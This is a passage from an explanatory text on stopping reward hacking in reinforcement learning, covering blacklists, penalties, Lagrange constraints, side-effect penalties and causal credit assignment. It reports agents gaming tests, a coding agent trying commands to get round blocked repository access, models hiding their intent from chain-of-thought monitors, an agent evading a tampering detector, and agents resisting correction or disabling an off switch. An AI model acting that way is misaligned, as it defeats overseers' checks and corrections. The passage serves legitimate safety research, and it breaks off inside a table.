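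Gui also counted two other behaviours as honest: coming across later changes while browsing a project's history in the usual way, and reproducing a fix remembered from training data. Allowing remembered fixes suits an owner who just wants a working program, but it suits a researcher less well if she wants to know whether the model can work out a repair, since remembering one doesn't show that it can.

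Gui thinks the models learned to look for answers in training environments that leaked them. The study trained no models, so it can't confirm this, but other developers have seen models earn reward from such leaks. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that did so during training by retrieving fixes from a project's history or copying code from leftover copies of the project. The team removed the leaks and protected the test files.

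A designer who knows which routes to exclude still has to decide which to tackle first. The choice depends on how often each route is used as well as how often it succeeds. In the Qwen team's review of its coding agent for *The Verification Horizon*, 30 percent of attempts showed signs of fitting the program to visible tests, and 52 percent of those passed, which is about 15.5 percent of all attempts. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed more often, but they were so rare that the successful ones made up only 3.1 percent of all attempts. Fitting to visible tests therefore affected about five times as many rewards, although some of those programs may also have been sound repairs.

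### When the reward rises because users change

Suppose a recommendation system earns reward based on its users' ratings. One user would initially rate documentaries 6 out of 10 and angry political clips 3. After the system shows her the clips for a month, she rates them 9 and documentaries 2. The system chose badly by her original tastes but well by her new ones.

The designer can't solve this by always using the original tastes, because that would also rule out a music course that teaches a beginner to love jazz. The course changes his ratings in much the same way, but most people would welcome it. If she always uses the new tastes, she approves the clips. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious, and the paper concludes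 that there may be no straightforward solution.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible changes in preference from manipulation. They point out that ordinary ratings miss two kinds of preference. One is meta-preferences, or preferences about what to like, as when someone has a prejudice and wishes she didn't. The other is preferences about how one's tastes form. On one account they cite, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. On another, unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want.

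The jazz student wanted to broaden his taste and knew what the course was for, so the change is permissible on both counts. The woman who watched the clips may wish she had never started to enjoy them, and she probably didn't notice it happening. A person's wishes about the result can also conflict with their wishes about the method. If an app used subliminal messages to make her enjoy exercise, she might be glad of the change and still object to how it was done.

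These distinctions help a designer ask better questions but don't give her a rule a computer could apply. People's meta-preferences (what they wish they liked) can be weak or inconsistent, and Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A system that can change people's preferences may also be able to change their meta-preferences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences change too much, and depend too much on context, to serve as the target for a general-purpose assistant. It proposes that the assistant instead follow standards suited to its role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. People already judge influence by role. They expect a teacher to change what pupils enjoy, but would be appalled if a pharmacist changed customers' tastes to sell more pills.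 Standards for a role are easier to write down than a theory of manipulation, though people have had little time to agree on any for AI assistants. A designer who can't decide which kinds of influence are legitimate may prefer to give the system no credit for gains that come through changes in users' tastes, even harmless ones.

### Blacklists and whitelists

After sorting the routes, the designer can write her decision as a blacklist, which allows everything except what it names, or as a whitelist, which allows only what it names. The four strategies for repairing a program show how much this choice matters. A policy that maximises the test score would behave as follows:

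| Rule | Strategy it chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | Editing the tests | −0.50 |
| Blacklist with test editing | Hard-coding the tested answers | 0.20 |
| Blacklist with test editing and hard-coding | Full genuine repair | 0.90 |
| Whitelist with only familiar partial repairs | Partial genuine repair | 0.60 |

The complete blacklist gives the best result, but the designer can seldom be sure that hers is complete. Let q be the chance that she has missed a cheat that scores higher than a full repair and is as harmful as editing the tests. The blacklist is then worth 0.90(1 − q) − 0.50q on average, which equals the whitelist's 0.60 when

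q = 0.30 / 1.40 ≈ 0.21

So she should choose the blacklist if she thinks the chance of such a cheat is below about 21 percent. If the missed cheat had a value of −50 instead, perhaps because it wipes a company's records, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.6 percent. Blacklists therefore suit cases where mistakes do little harm and the designer can correct them, while a whitelist is safer when a single mistake would be ruinous.

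The whitelist looks weak here because it leaves out full repairs. The designer could allow "any genuine repair" and get 0.90, but she would then need a reliable way to recognise genuine repairs. If she had one, she could reward them directly, without a list. Whitelists are more practical when they name things a computer can recognise, such as the files an agent may change.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubt that anyone can write a complete blacklist for ethical conduct, and say it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. They compare the problem to drafting laws, because people who stand to gain from a loophole will work hard to find one. Laws still work tolerably well, partly because judges can consider a law's purpose when a case arises that its drafters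 didn't foresee, but a fixed list of banned actions has no such safeguard.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An older argument holds that blacklists fail predictably, because the AI moves to a similar strategy that isn't banned. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine, and when they ban all known drugs, it starts looking for a new one. When they ban anyone or anything from drugging people by force, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

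Each ban removes a plan but leaves in place whatever made the plan score well. Similar plans usually share that feature, so the next-best option tends to be a close relative of the one just banned. Arbital gives three conditions under which designers should expect this:

- The system selects actions for their results, or some other search does so, and the search moves on to a substitute when one option is blocked.
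- The possible actions are too varied for the designers to describe every substitute. In noughts and crosses they could check every square, so a ban on the centre would leave no surprises.
- The system's goal doesn't fully capture what the designers value. Nobody can list every good move in chess, but a program with an exact definition of winning doesn't need a list of banned moves.

The table of four strategies doesn't meet the second condition, so two bans are enough. Eurisko's wargame met all three conditions. By Lenat's account, the directors' rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. One let a damaged ship sink itself so it wouldn't make the rest of the fleet less agile.

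Arbital concludes that an advanced AI should choose only from strategies that its designers have actively approved. In the discussion below the entry, a critic agrees that patching a badly defined goal is hopeless, but doubts that anyone would build a system to maximise one thing minus a makeshift list of penalties. The entry's author replies that advanced systems will probably search for a maximum at some point, however their designers describe them. The critic was too optimistic about what people would build. The Qwen team's monitor reduces a coding agent's reward for a growing list of shortcuts, which is very close to the design the critic doubted anyone would build.

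Another reply is that an agent may generalize from individual patches. If its designers forbid editing one test file, then another, then the program that runs the tests, it could infer that it should leave the whole checking process alone. This reply is strongest when the system already has the relevant human concept, as language models often do, and when the bans have an obvious common purpose.

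The case for relying on patches is weaker when several rules fit the same patches. As in Byrnes's example of undetected lies, the agent could learn either not to cheat or not to get caught, and it can't tell from the patches alone which its designers meant. Arbital adds that "low-value" is a simple phrase for a very complicated category, so a modest set of examples is unlikely to pin it down. How well today's models generalise from patches has to be tested by experiment, because the thought experiment with the happy drugs can't settle it.

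A more optimistic reply is that designers can leave some loopholes open if the worst plans earn less reward on average than the intended one, and a few well-chosen constraints may be enough to ensure this. Suppose an agent earns reward for the money it raises for a charity. An honest appeal has a 95 percent chance of raising $1 million, and a fraud has a 10 percent chance of raising $50 million. On average the fraud raises $5 million and the appeal $950,000, so an agent that maximises average reward chooses fraud. If the reward stops rising at $1 million, the fraud counts for only $100,000 on average, and the agent chooses the appeal. A deadline can work similarly, by ruling out plans that need years of preparation.

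Caps and deadlines discourage plans that are harder than the intended task and attractive only because of an enormous reward. They do little against easy shortcuts. Editing a test is easier than repairing a program, so a cap or a deadline might even make editing the test more attractive. Caps and deadlines also make a system less useful for large or long projects, so developers may be reluctant to adopt them.

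### What happened when a team blocked the shortcuts

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes this problem in the training of a coding agent. The tasks came from real software projects whose official fixes were already online. Agents could find these fixes in a project's records, so the Qwen team removed the later changes and the links to the original online project before training. As the agent improved, it began trying other commands to reconnect to the original project or download its history.

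All three of Arbital's conditions applied. Training reinforced whatever passed the tests, there are many ways to fetch a file on a computer, and a copied fix passed the tests as well as an original one. The team blocked commands that appeared to fetch material from a project's online repository and told the agent each time that the action was prohibited. It didn't cut off the internet entirely because agents also need it to install software and read documentation.

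This was still a blacklist, but it covered a whole class of actions and so left fewer close substitutes. After inspecting records of the agent's work, the team reported that the blocker had effectively eliminated the cheating. That claim rests on the team's own reading, which would miss any shortcut the readers didn't recognise. With the blocker in place, the agent's average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130 during training. That would make sense if the agent was now solving problems it had previously looked up, though the team describes the change only as a new ability to work on longer tasks.

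Closing shortcuts can lower an agent's score even as its work improves. This happened when the Qwen team trained another model with the monitor from *The Verification Horizon*. The effect was largest on SWE-bench Verified, where the overall pass rate was 12 points lower with the monitor, but the share of tasks passed without a detected shortcut rose from 36.5 to 65.0 percent.

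## Excluding gains by penalty or constraint

A designer can keep the original reward and subtract a penalty for unwanted behaviour. The Qwen team did this when training its coding agent, using a monitor that lowered the reward whenever it detected a shortcut. A designer can instead set a limit on the behaviour and let training raise the reward as far as that limit allows. Both methods require a numerical measure of the behaviour and work only as well as that measure.

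### Writing down a penalty and a limit

Let R be the reward for an attempt and C its cost, a number that measures the unwanted behaviour. C might be 1 when a detector flags the attempt and 0 when it doesn't. With a penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[R − λC]

where E stands for the average over many attempts and λ is the size of the penalty. With a limit, training looks for the policy that maximises

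E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ ε

where ε is the highest average cost the designer will tolerate. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, consisting of states, actions, the probabilities that connect them and a reward. Adding a limit like this one makes it a constrained Markov decision process.

Setting a limit on flagged attempts is sometimes much easier than setting a penalty for them, because the designer has to say how many attempts she will accept rather than how much reward would make up for each one. A company may know that it wants fewer than one in a thousand of its assistant's answers to reveal private data, but have no idea how many points to deduct for a leak.

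### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a detector examines attempts to repair a program and flags 50% of those that edit the tests, 20% of those that use hard-coding, and 5% of genuine repairs. A strategy's average score then falls by the penalty multiplied by the strategy's chance of being flagged.

| Strategy | Chance of a flag | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
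| Partial genuine repair | 0.05 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| Full genuine repair | 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.870 |
| Hard-coding the tested answers | 0.20 | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| Editing the tests | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.700 |

A penalty of 0.3 puts an end to test editing but leaves hard-coding ahead of the full repair. The full repair wins only when

0.90 − 0.05λ > 0.98 − 0.20λ

which means that λ must be greater than 0.08/0.15, or about 0.53. In general, the penalty has to exceed the cheat's advantage in score divided by the difference between its chance of a flag and that of honest work. The harm the cheat does appears nowhere in this calculation. Editing the tests is the most damaging strategy in the table, yet a penalty of about 0.22 is enough to put the full repair ahead of it, because the detector catches it so often.

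A penalty therefore depends on what the detector flags, which may differ from what the agent did. Suppose the agent learns to scatter the memorised weekdays across several functions, so that the detector flags hard-coding only one time in ten. The required penalty then rises to 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and with a penalty of 0.6, hard-coding again scores highest, at 0.92. If the detector flags disguised hard-coding no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough. The policy can evade a penalty by disguising the same cheat, as well as by switching to a similar one that nobody has banned.

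Very large penalties cause a different problem, because the detector sometimes flags honest work too. If leaving the program alone scores 0 and never raises a flag, a penalty above 18 makes even a full repair score worse than doing nothing.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A common way to enforce a limit is to turn it back into a penalty and change the size of that penalty during training. The adjustable λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the rule is

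λ ← max(0, λ + α(E[C] − ε))

where α sets the size of the steps. While the average cost is above the limit, the multiplier rises and the penalty gets heavier. Once the cost drops below the limit, the multiplier falls again, though never below zero.

Suppose the designer allows one flag in every ten attempts and sets α to 1. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the policy immediately switches to whichever strategy has the highest penalised score.

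| Round | Multiplier | Strategy with the highest score | Share of attempts flagged | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Editing the tests | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Hard-coding | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Hard-coding | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Full repair | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 | Full repair | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0.50 | Hard-coding | 0.20 | +0.10 |

From the third round on, the policy repeats a cycle of one round of hard-coding and two of full repair. On average, exactly one in ten of its programs is flagged, which meets the limit, but a third of them are hard-coded. The average true value of all its programs is 0.67, slightly less than the base policy's before training. A real policy changes gradually, so it would probably stay near a mixture of the two strategies, with much the same result.

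The designer set the limit high enough to allow for some false alarms, and the agent learned to use that allowance to cheat. In this example the right limit is 0.05, the rate at which the detector flags honest repairs. Any lower limit would also rule out honest repairs. To find that rate, she would have to run the detector on work that people had checked by hand, and repeat this as the agent's work changed.

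### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A model that is about to cheat often writes that down too, so a detector can look for signs of cheating there. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its reasoning looked suspicious. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning but continued to cheat.

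In terms of the calculation above, the penalty reduced the chance of a flag but did not stop the cheating. It also deprived the developers of a source of evidence, because reasoning that once revealed the cheating now looked innocent. OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was not to show graders the chain of thought. Under such a rule, the grader has to judge the agent's actions and their results.

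An agent can disguise its actions, but less easily than its intentions. It can describe its plan in any words or leave it out, but it can't download somebody else's solution without running a command to do so. A record of the agent's actions, like the one the Qwen team's monitor used, is therefore probably a more reliable basis for a penalty than the agent's stated plan, provided the monitor recognises the command.

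### Penalising part of a learned reward

Padding and needless refusals involve no suspicious commands, so a designer has to look for them in the answers. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such habits by comparing a language model's answers before and after training on human feedback, and reconstructing a reward that would explain the change. For each prompt, a network saw one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and learned to score the trained model's answer highest. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of reward models the researchers already knew.

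They then split each score into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features. Some features corresponded to recognisable habits, such as restating the question or using stock phrases of refusal. To find the features behind reward hacking, the method needs about 100 to 500 answers that people have identified as hacks. It picks out every feature that raises the score of these answers and contributes at least two standard deviations more to them than it usually does. These features make up the hacking component, R_hack, and the rest make up the clean component, R_clean.

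Beigi and colleagues retrained the model with each form of exclusion. The penalty version maximised R_clean − η · R_hack, where η sets the penalty's strength. The constrained version maximised R_clean while keeping average R_hack below a ceiling, typically 10 to 20 percent of its original value, and adjusted a multiplier by the rule given above. The table compares both versions with ordinary training and with a simple length penalty. The gold reward is a separate measure that stands in for true quality, and the gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward.

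| Training | Gold reward | Gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Penalty on length | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Penalty on the hacking component | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Limit on the hacking component | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The penalty and the limit did about equally well, so the main advantage of the limit is that nobody has to tune η by hand. Leaving the hacking component out of the reward without penalising it closed less of the gap, to 0.62. This makes sense because the retraining began with a model that had already learned the bad behaviours, and no longer rewarding a behaviour does little to train it away.

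These results are encouraging because the penalty included neither the gold reward nor the refusal rate, so the model evidently did more than lower its score on the detector. But the experiments covered only three well-known kinds of hacking, in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The detector also picked out the hacked answer from a pair of one hacked and one ordinary answer only 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the kind of hacking.

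Beigi and colleagues also write that the limit guarantees a low level of hacking once training has converged. The guarantee can cover only the component they measure. They concede that collecting the labelled examples requires some idea of what hacking looks like, so the method is less useful against hacks nobody anticipated. It also can't repair a model until the flawed training has finished.

### Penalising side effects

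Some researchers have tried to write a penalty that needs no examples of the harm. Instead of listing everything the agent must not damage, the designer penalises it for changing the world more than its task requires. Amodei and colleagues suggested this in 2016 and pointed out problems with the obvious versions. If the penalty depends on how far the world has moved from its initial state, the agent will resist every change, including those caused by nature or other people. Penalising the agent's influence over its surroundings could lead it to destroy a vase, because it would reduce its influence by losing the option of breaking the vase later.

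Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the problem into two choices. In their scheme the agent receives

r − β · d(s, b)

where r is the task reward, s is the current state of the world, and b is a baseline, the state with which the designer compares it. The function d measures the deviation between the two, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

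They chose a penalty because a strict limit would be too rigid for such a general rule. A robot forbidden to do anything irreversible couldn't break eggs to make an omelette, however much its owner wanted one. A penalty can be heavy enough to stop the robot from breaking a vase in its path to save a few seconds, but light enough to let it break the eggs.

The simplest way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent could get back to the baseline. This treats every irreversible act as equally bad, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how much of the world the agent has put out of reach:

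d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (it cannot get there) to 1 (it is already there).

In one of their test puzzles, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per step. The shortest route involves pushing the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route involves pushing it aside. Neither push can be exactly reversed, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Suppose the room has ten possible states. The shortest route takes five steps and puts six states out of reach, while the longer route takes seven steps and puts one out of reach. Suppose also that β is 10 and the agent incurs the penalty once.

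| Measure of deviation | Total for pushing the box into the corner | Total for pushing it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent return to the baseline? | 50 − 5 − 10 = 35 | 50 − 7 − 10 = 33 |
| Relative reachability | 50 − 5 − 6 = 39 | 50 − 7 − 1 = 42 |

In the experiments, too, agents trained with the simple measure pushed the box into the corner, while those trained with relative reachability pushed it aside.

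### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. Besides the main reward R, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each action a in state s, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could still earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in what the agent could achieve, as a proportion of what it could achieve by doing nothing.

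Suppose an agent that waits could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary rewards. If it breaks a vase, those figures become 10, 2 and 4, a total change of 4 out of 20. If it starts to walk round the vase, they become 9.5, 6 and 3.5, a total change of 1 out of 20. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty is 0.13 for breaking the vase and 0.03 for walking round it.

Turner and colleagues argue that even random goals can protect things people care about, because very different goals often depend on the same things. A broken vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. In the box puzzle, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

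The penalty counts increases in the agent's ability as well as losses. This is meant to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, which would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal. In the experiments, a penalty on losses alone did not prevent the agent from disabling the switch.

The most basic failure of such penalties is that the agent does nothing. In these puzzles, reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can't get any auxiliary reward afterwards, so all the Q-values fall to zero. The fraction in the formula then equals 1, and a goal worth 1 point yields only 1 − λ. With λ = 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing. With λ = 1.2, it would lose 0.2, so it never finishes. The designer can start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent begins to act, but the agent may still act unsafely at that setting.

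### Which world to compare with

The baseline causes more trouble than the measure of deviation. Researchers have tried three main options, and each can encourage behaviour that nobody wants.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent interferes with other people | It takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
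| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent doesn't clean up after itself | It leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

The rescued vase shows how a penalty can defeat the purpose of the task. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent loses points for it at every step. Suppose the rescue earns 50 points and the agent loses 1 point for an intact vase at each of the 18 remaining steps. The agent ends with 32 points if it leaves the vase in safety, and with nearly 50 if it promptly puts the vase back on the belt.

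Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by reversing it. With this baseline and a perfect model of its surroundings, their agent passed all five of their tests, which included the vase and an off switch. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, so the method may be unreliable where no perfect model exists.

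Comparing one action at a time can miss delayed harm. Once an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next. The usual fix is to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing after each action, and to penalize it in advance for any harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this isn't enough. An agent going to the shop has to open the front door, and it is penalized at that point for the vase that the wind would knock over if the door stayed open. The penalty applies whether or not the agent later closes the door, so it has no reason to go back and close it.

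Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both undo an earlier effect of the agent's actions. People want the door closed because the draught was a by-product of going out, but they want the vase kept off the belt because saving it was the task. Comparing states of the world does not reveal which effect was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues proposed putting that information into the task reward by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argued that an agent receiving continuing reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They added that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and concluded that the problem was still unsolved.

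Doing nothing isn't always a safe standard of comparison. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and her colleagues noted in 2018 that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that the world is so sensitive that almost any movement eventually changes something large, such as next month's weather. A penalty that counts every such change will keep the agent still, unless the designer makes it so light that it no longer prevents real damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. To avoid it, the designer has to specify which changes matter, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

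### Larger tests and language-model agents

The early puzzles had only dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game that has billions of states and in which patterns of living cells grow and die on their own. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a network derived from random exploration, and measured how much the agent disturbed green patterns that its task reward ignored.

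On the hardest of the four tasks, where new cells kept appearing, the agent caused 39 percent of the side effects that an ordinarily trained agent did and earned 11 percent more reward. On the other three, its side effects were 28, 63 and about 75 percent of the ordinary level, and it earned less reward than the ordinary agent on one of them. A crude penalty on distance from the starting state led to fewer side effects on two of these three tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it. On the task with new cells, agents trained with the crude penalty usually earned nothing, much as Amodei and colleagues would have predicted. When Turner and colleagues made their penalty heavier, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

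These methods have had little influence so far on how developers train language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation, for example by letting an agent act on simulated tools, and have seldom trained agents to avoid them. One practical obstacle is that nobody can list the states a coding agent might reach or compute what it could achieve from each. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace those quantities with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. They adjust the weight of the penalty while the agent works, using a rule much like the one for a Lagrange multiplier.

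Even a perfect side-effect penalty would exclude only some illegitimate gains. It could stop an agent from deleting the owner's files to free space. But an agent that hard-codes weekdays into a program instead of repairing it changes the same file that a genuine repair would and leaves the rest of the computer unchanged, so it would receive almost no penalty.

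## Excluding gains by choosing what the agent is credited for

A penalty works only when something detects the unwanted act. A designer can avoid relying on detection by changing how training assigns credit, so that the act earns nothing even if it goes undetected. For example, an agent that gains nothing by editing the tests has no reason to edit them or to learn to hide the edits. To arrange this, the designer has to know how each action leads to reward and which of those routes to exclude when assigning credit.

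### Drawing the routes to reward

Researchers draw these routes in a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's actions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first can affect the second. For an agent that repairs a program, the diagram would include these two paths:

- action → program → test result → reward
- action → test files → test result → reward

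The designer wants the agent to raise its reward only by the upper path. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* relies on a rule for reading such diagrams. An agent can have a reason to control something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. If no such path passes through the test files, the agent has nothing to gain by changing them.

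The rule can only show that an agent has no reason to influence something. For instance, if an agent can cut the grader's power supply, there is a path from its actions through the power supply to its reward, but cutting the power might not raise the score.

A designer can sometimes prevent the agent from influencing something it shouldn't, for example by grading with a copy of the tests that the agent can't reach. The four designs below are for cases where that is impossible or not enough. With these designs, the agent can still influence the test files or a user's tastes, but the calculation of its credit leaves that influence out.

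### Scoring plans with today's reward function

Some agents plan by predicting the outcome of each course of action and adding up the rewards. If such an agent can alter its reward function, it will normally count the rewards that the altered function would give. Under current-reward optimisation, the agent instead scores every predicted future with its current reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for a hypothetical program that could rewrite all of its own code.

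In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, an agent that altered its reward function to raise the value of a rock could earn 5 for a delivery that the original function scores at −3. Under current-reward optimisation, that plan still scores −3, while delivering the diamond alone scores 1, so the agent gains nothing by altering the function.

People also change reward functions, usually to correct them, and whether an agent resists depends on whether its planning accounts for how the change would affect its later behaviour. Suppose the designers have mistakenly given the agent a function that rewards rocks, and a user standing on the grid will change it to reward diamonds if the agent passes by. An agent that accounts for the change predicts that it would stop collecting rocks. The current function scores that as a loss, so the agent avoids the user. An agent that plans as if the current function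 would guide all its future choices expects no loss from meeting the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

An agent that avoids corrections also protects its reward function from accidental damage, so *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice between this agent and a correctable one as a trade-off. A designer with any doubt about her reward should probably prefer the correctable one.

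The method assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might alter it to convince them that it would cooperate. The method also doesn't help if the agent falsifies the function's input, for example by taping a picture of a diamond over its camera lens. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of the camera image, because to plan, the agent needs accurate beliefs about where the diamonds are. The designer would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are patterns of activity in a neural network.

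This analysis covers ideal planners in tiny worlds and leaves practical algorithms to later work. Typical reinforcement learning for language models doesn't give the designer an explicit plan to rescore. It reinforces whatever behavior earned reward, including editing the tests, so the closest equivalent for these models is to grade every attempt with the original tests.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

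If the feedback comes from a person, or through equipment that the agent can reach, there may be no grader free of the agent's influence. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for this situation in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the policy independently draws two actions. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training then makes the action it asked about more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's answer.

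The supervisor answers with an approval score, a judgement of how good the action would be in the long run. Because the score already includes long-run effects, training can favour the highest-scoring action and ignore all later feedback.

Suppose a policy works honestly half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, but whenever the agent tampers, the next score to arrive is 10 points too high.

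| Action being judged | True approval | Average score if the agent took that action | Average score if it took an independently drawn action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

When the agent gets feedback on the action it took, tampering scores 9 points higher than honest work. When it gets feedback on an independently chosen action instead, the 10 points added by tampering are equally likely to go to either action's score. This raises both averages by 5, so honest work stays ahead by the true difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues proved that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to every score. On average, training then changes the policy exactly as it would with uncorrupted feedback.

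Many kinds of tampering don't meet that condition. Suppose the agent persuades the supervisor that tampering is excellent, so he scores it at 10 but still scores honest work at 1. A question about tampering now gets 10 half the time and 0 half the time. The average is 5, which is more than honest work gets.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world built to study tampering. The agent collected small apples worth 1 each, then opened a door to reach a large one worth 10. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table gives results for ordinary training, with and without a penalty, and for the approval methods based on policy gradients, a common family of learning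 algorithms.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward minus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Even an agent with nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks did so in 6 percent of episodes, so decoupled approval did as well on this measure as anyone could expect. But most of the improvement came from switching to approval and ignoring later feedback. Agents trained that way no longer went looking for the blocks, though they still threw one if they came across it while gathering apples. Asking about an independent action removed the remaining incentive to do this. With another learning algorithm, Q-learning, this change reduced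 tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector during training, a problem also seen with other detectors. The detector caught all tampering by an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

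These are averages over only two training runs per method. The approval scores came from a network that had learned from the true reward, which made the supervisor far better informed than most people would be. At every step, a human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out and foresee their consequences.

### Leaving out one path

Designers may also want to exclude influence on things other than the reward mechanism. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one where the right state is hard for designers to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A reader's taste in news is one example. The designer doesn't have to decide which changes of taste are permissible, because the system gets no credit for the effects of any of them.

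The system still gets credit for everything else its action achieves. To calculate this, the designer predicts what the delicate variable would have been if the system had taken some default action, and works out the reward as if the variable had that value. Training then looks for the action a that maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is the total reward, ā is the default action and Z_ā is the natural value of the delicate variable, meaning the value it would have had after ā.

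Suppose a news site can show a reader article X or article Y. On average, X gets 0.5 clicks now and 0.5 later. Y gets 0.4 now and 0.9 later, because it shifts her taste towards articles she will click on more often. With her natural taste, she would click 0.5 times later whichever article she had read.

| Article | Clicks now | Later clicks with her actual taste | Full credit | Later clicks with her natural taste | Credit without the path through taste |
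|---|---|---|---|---|---|
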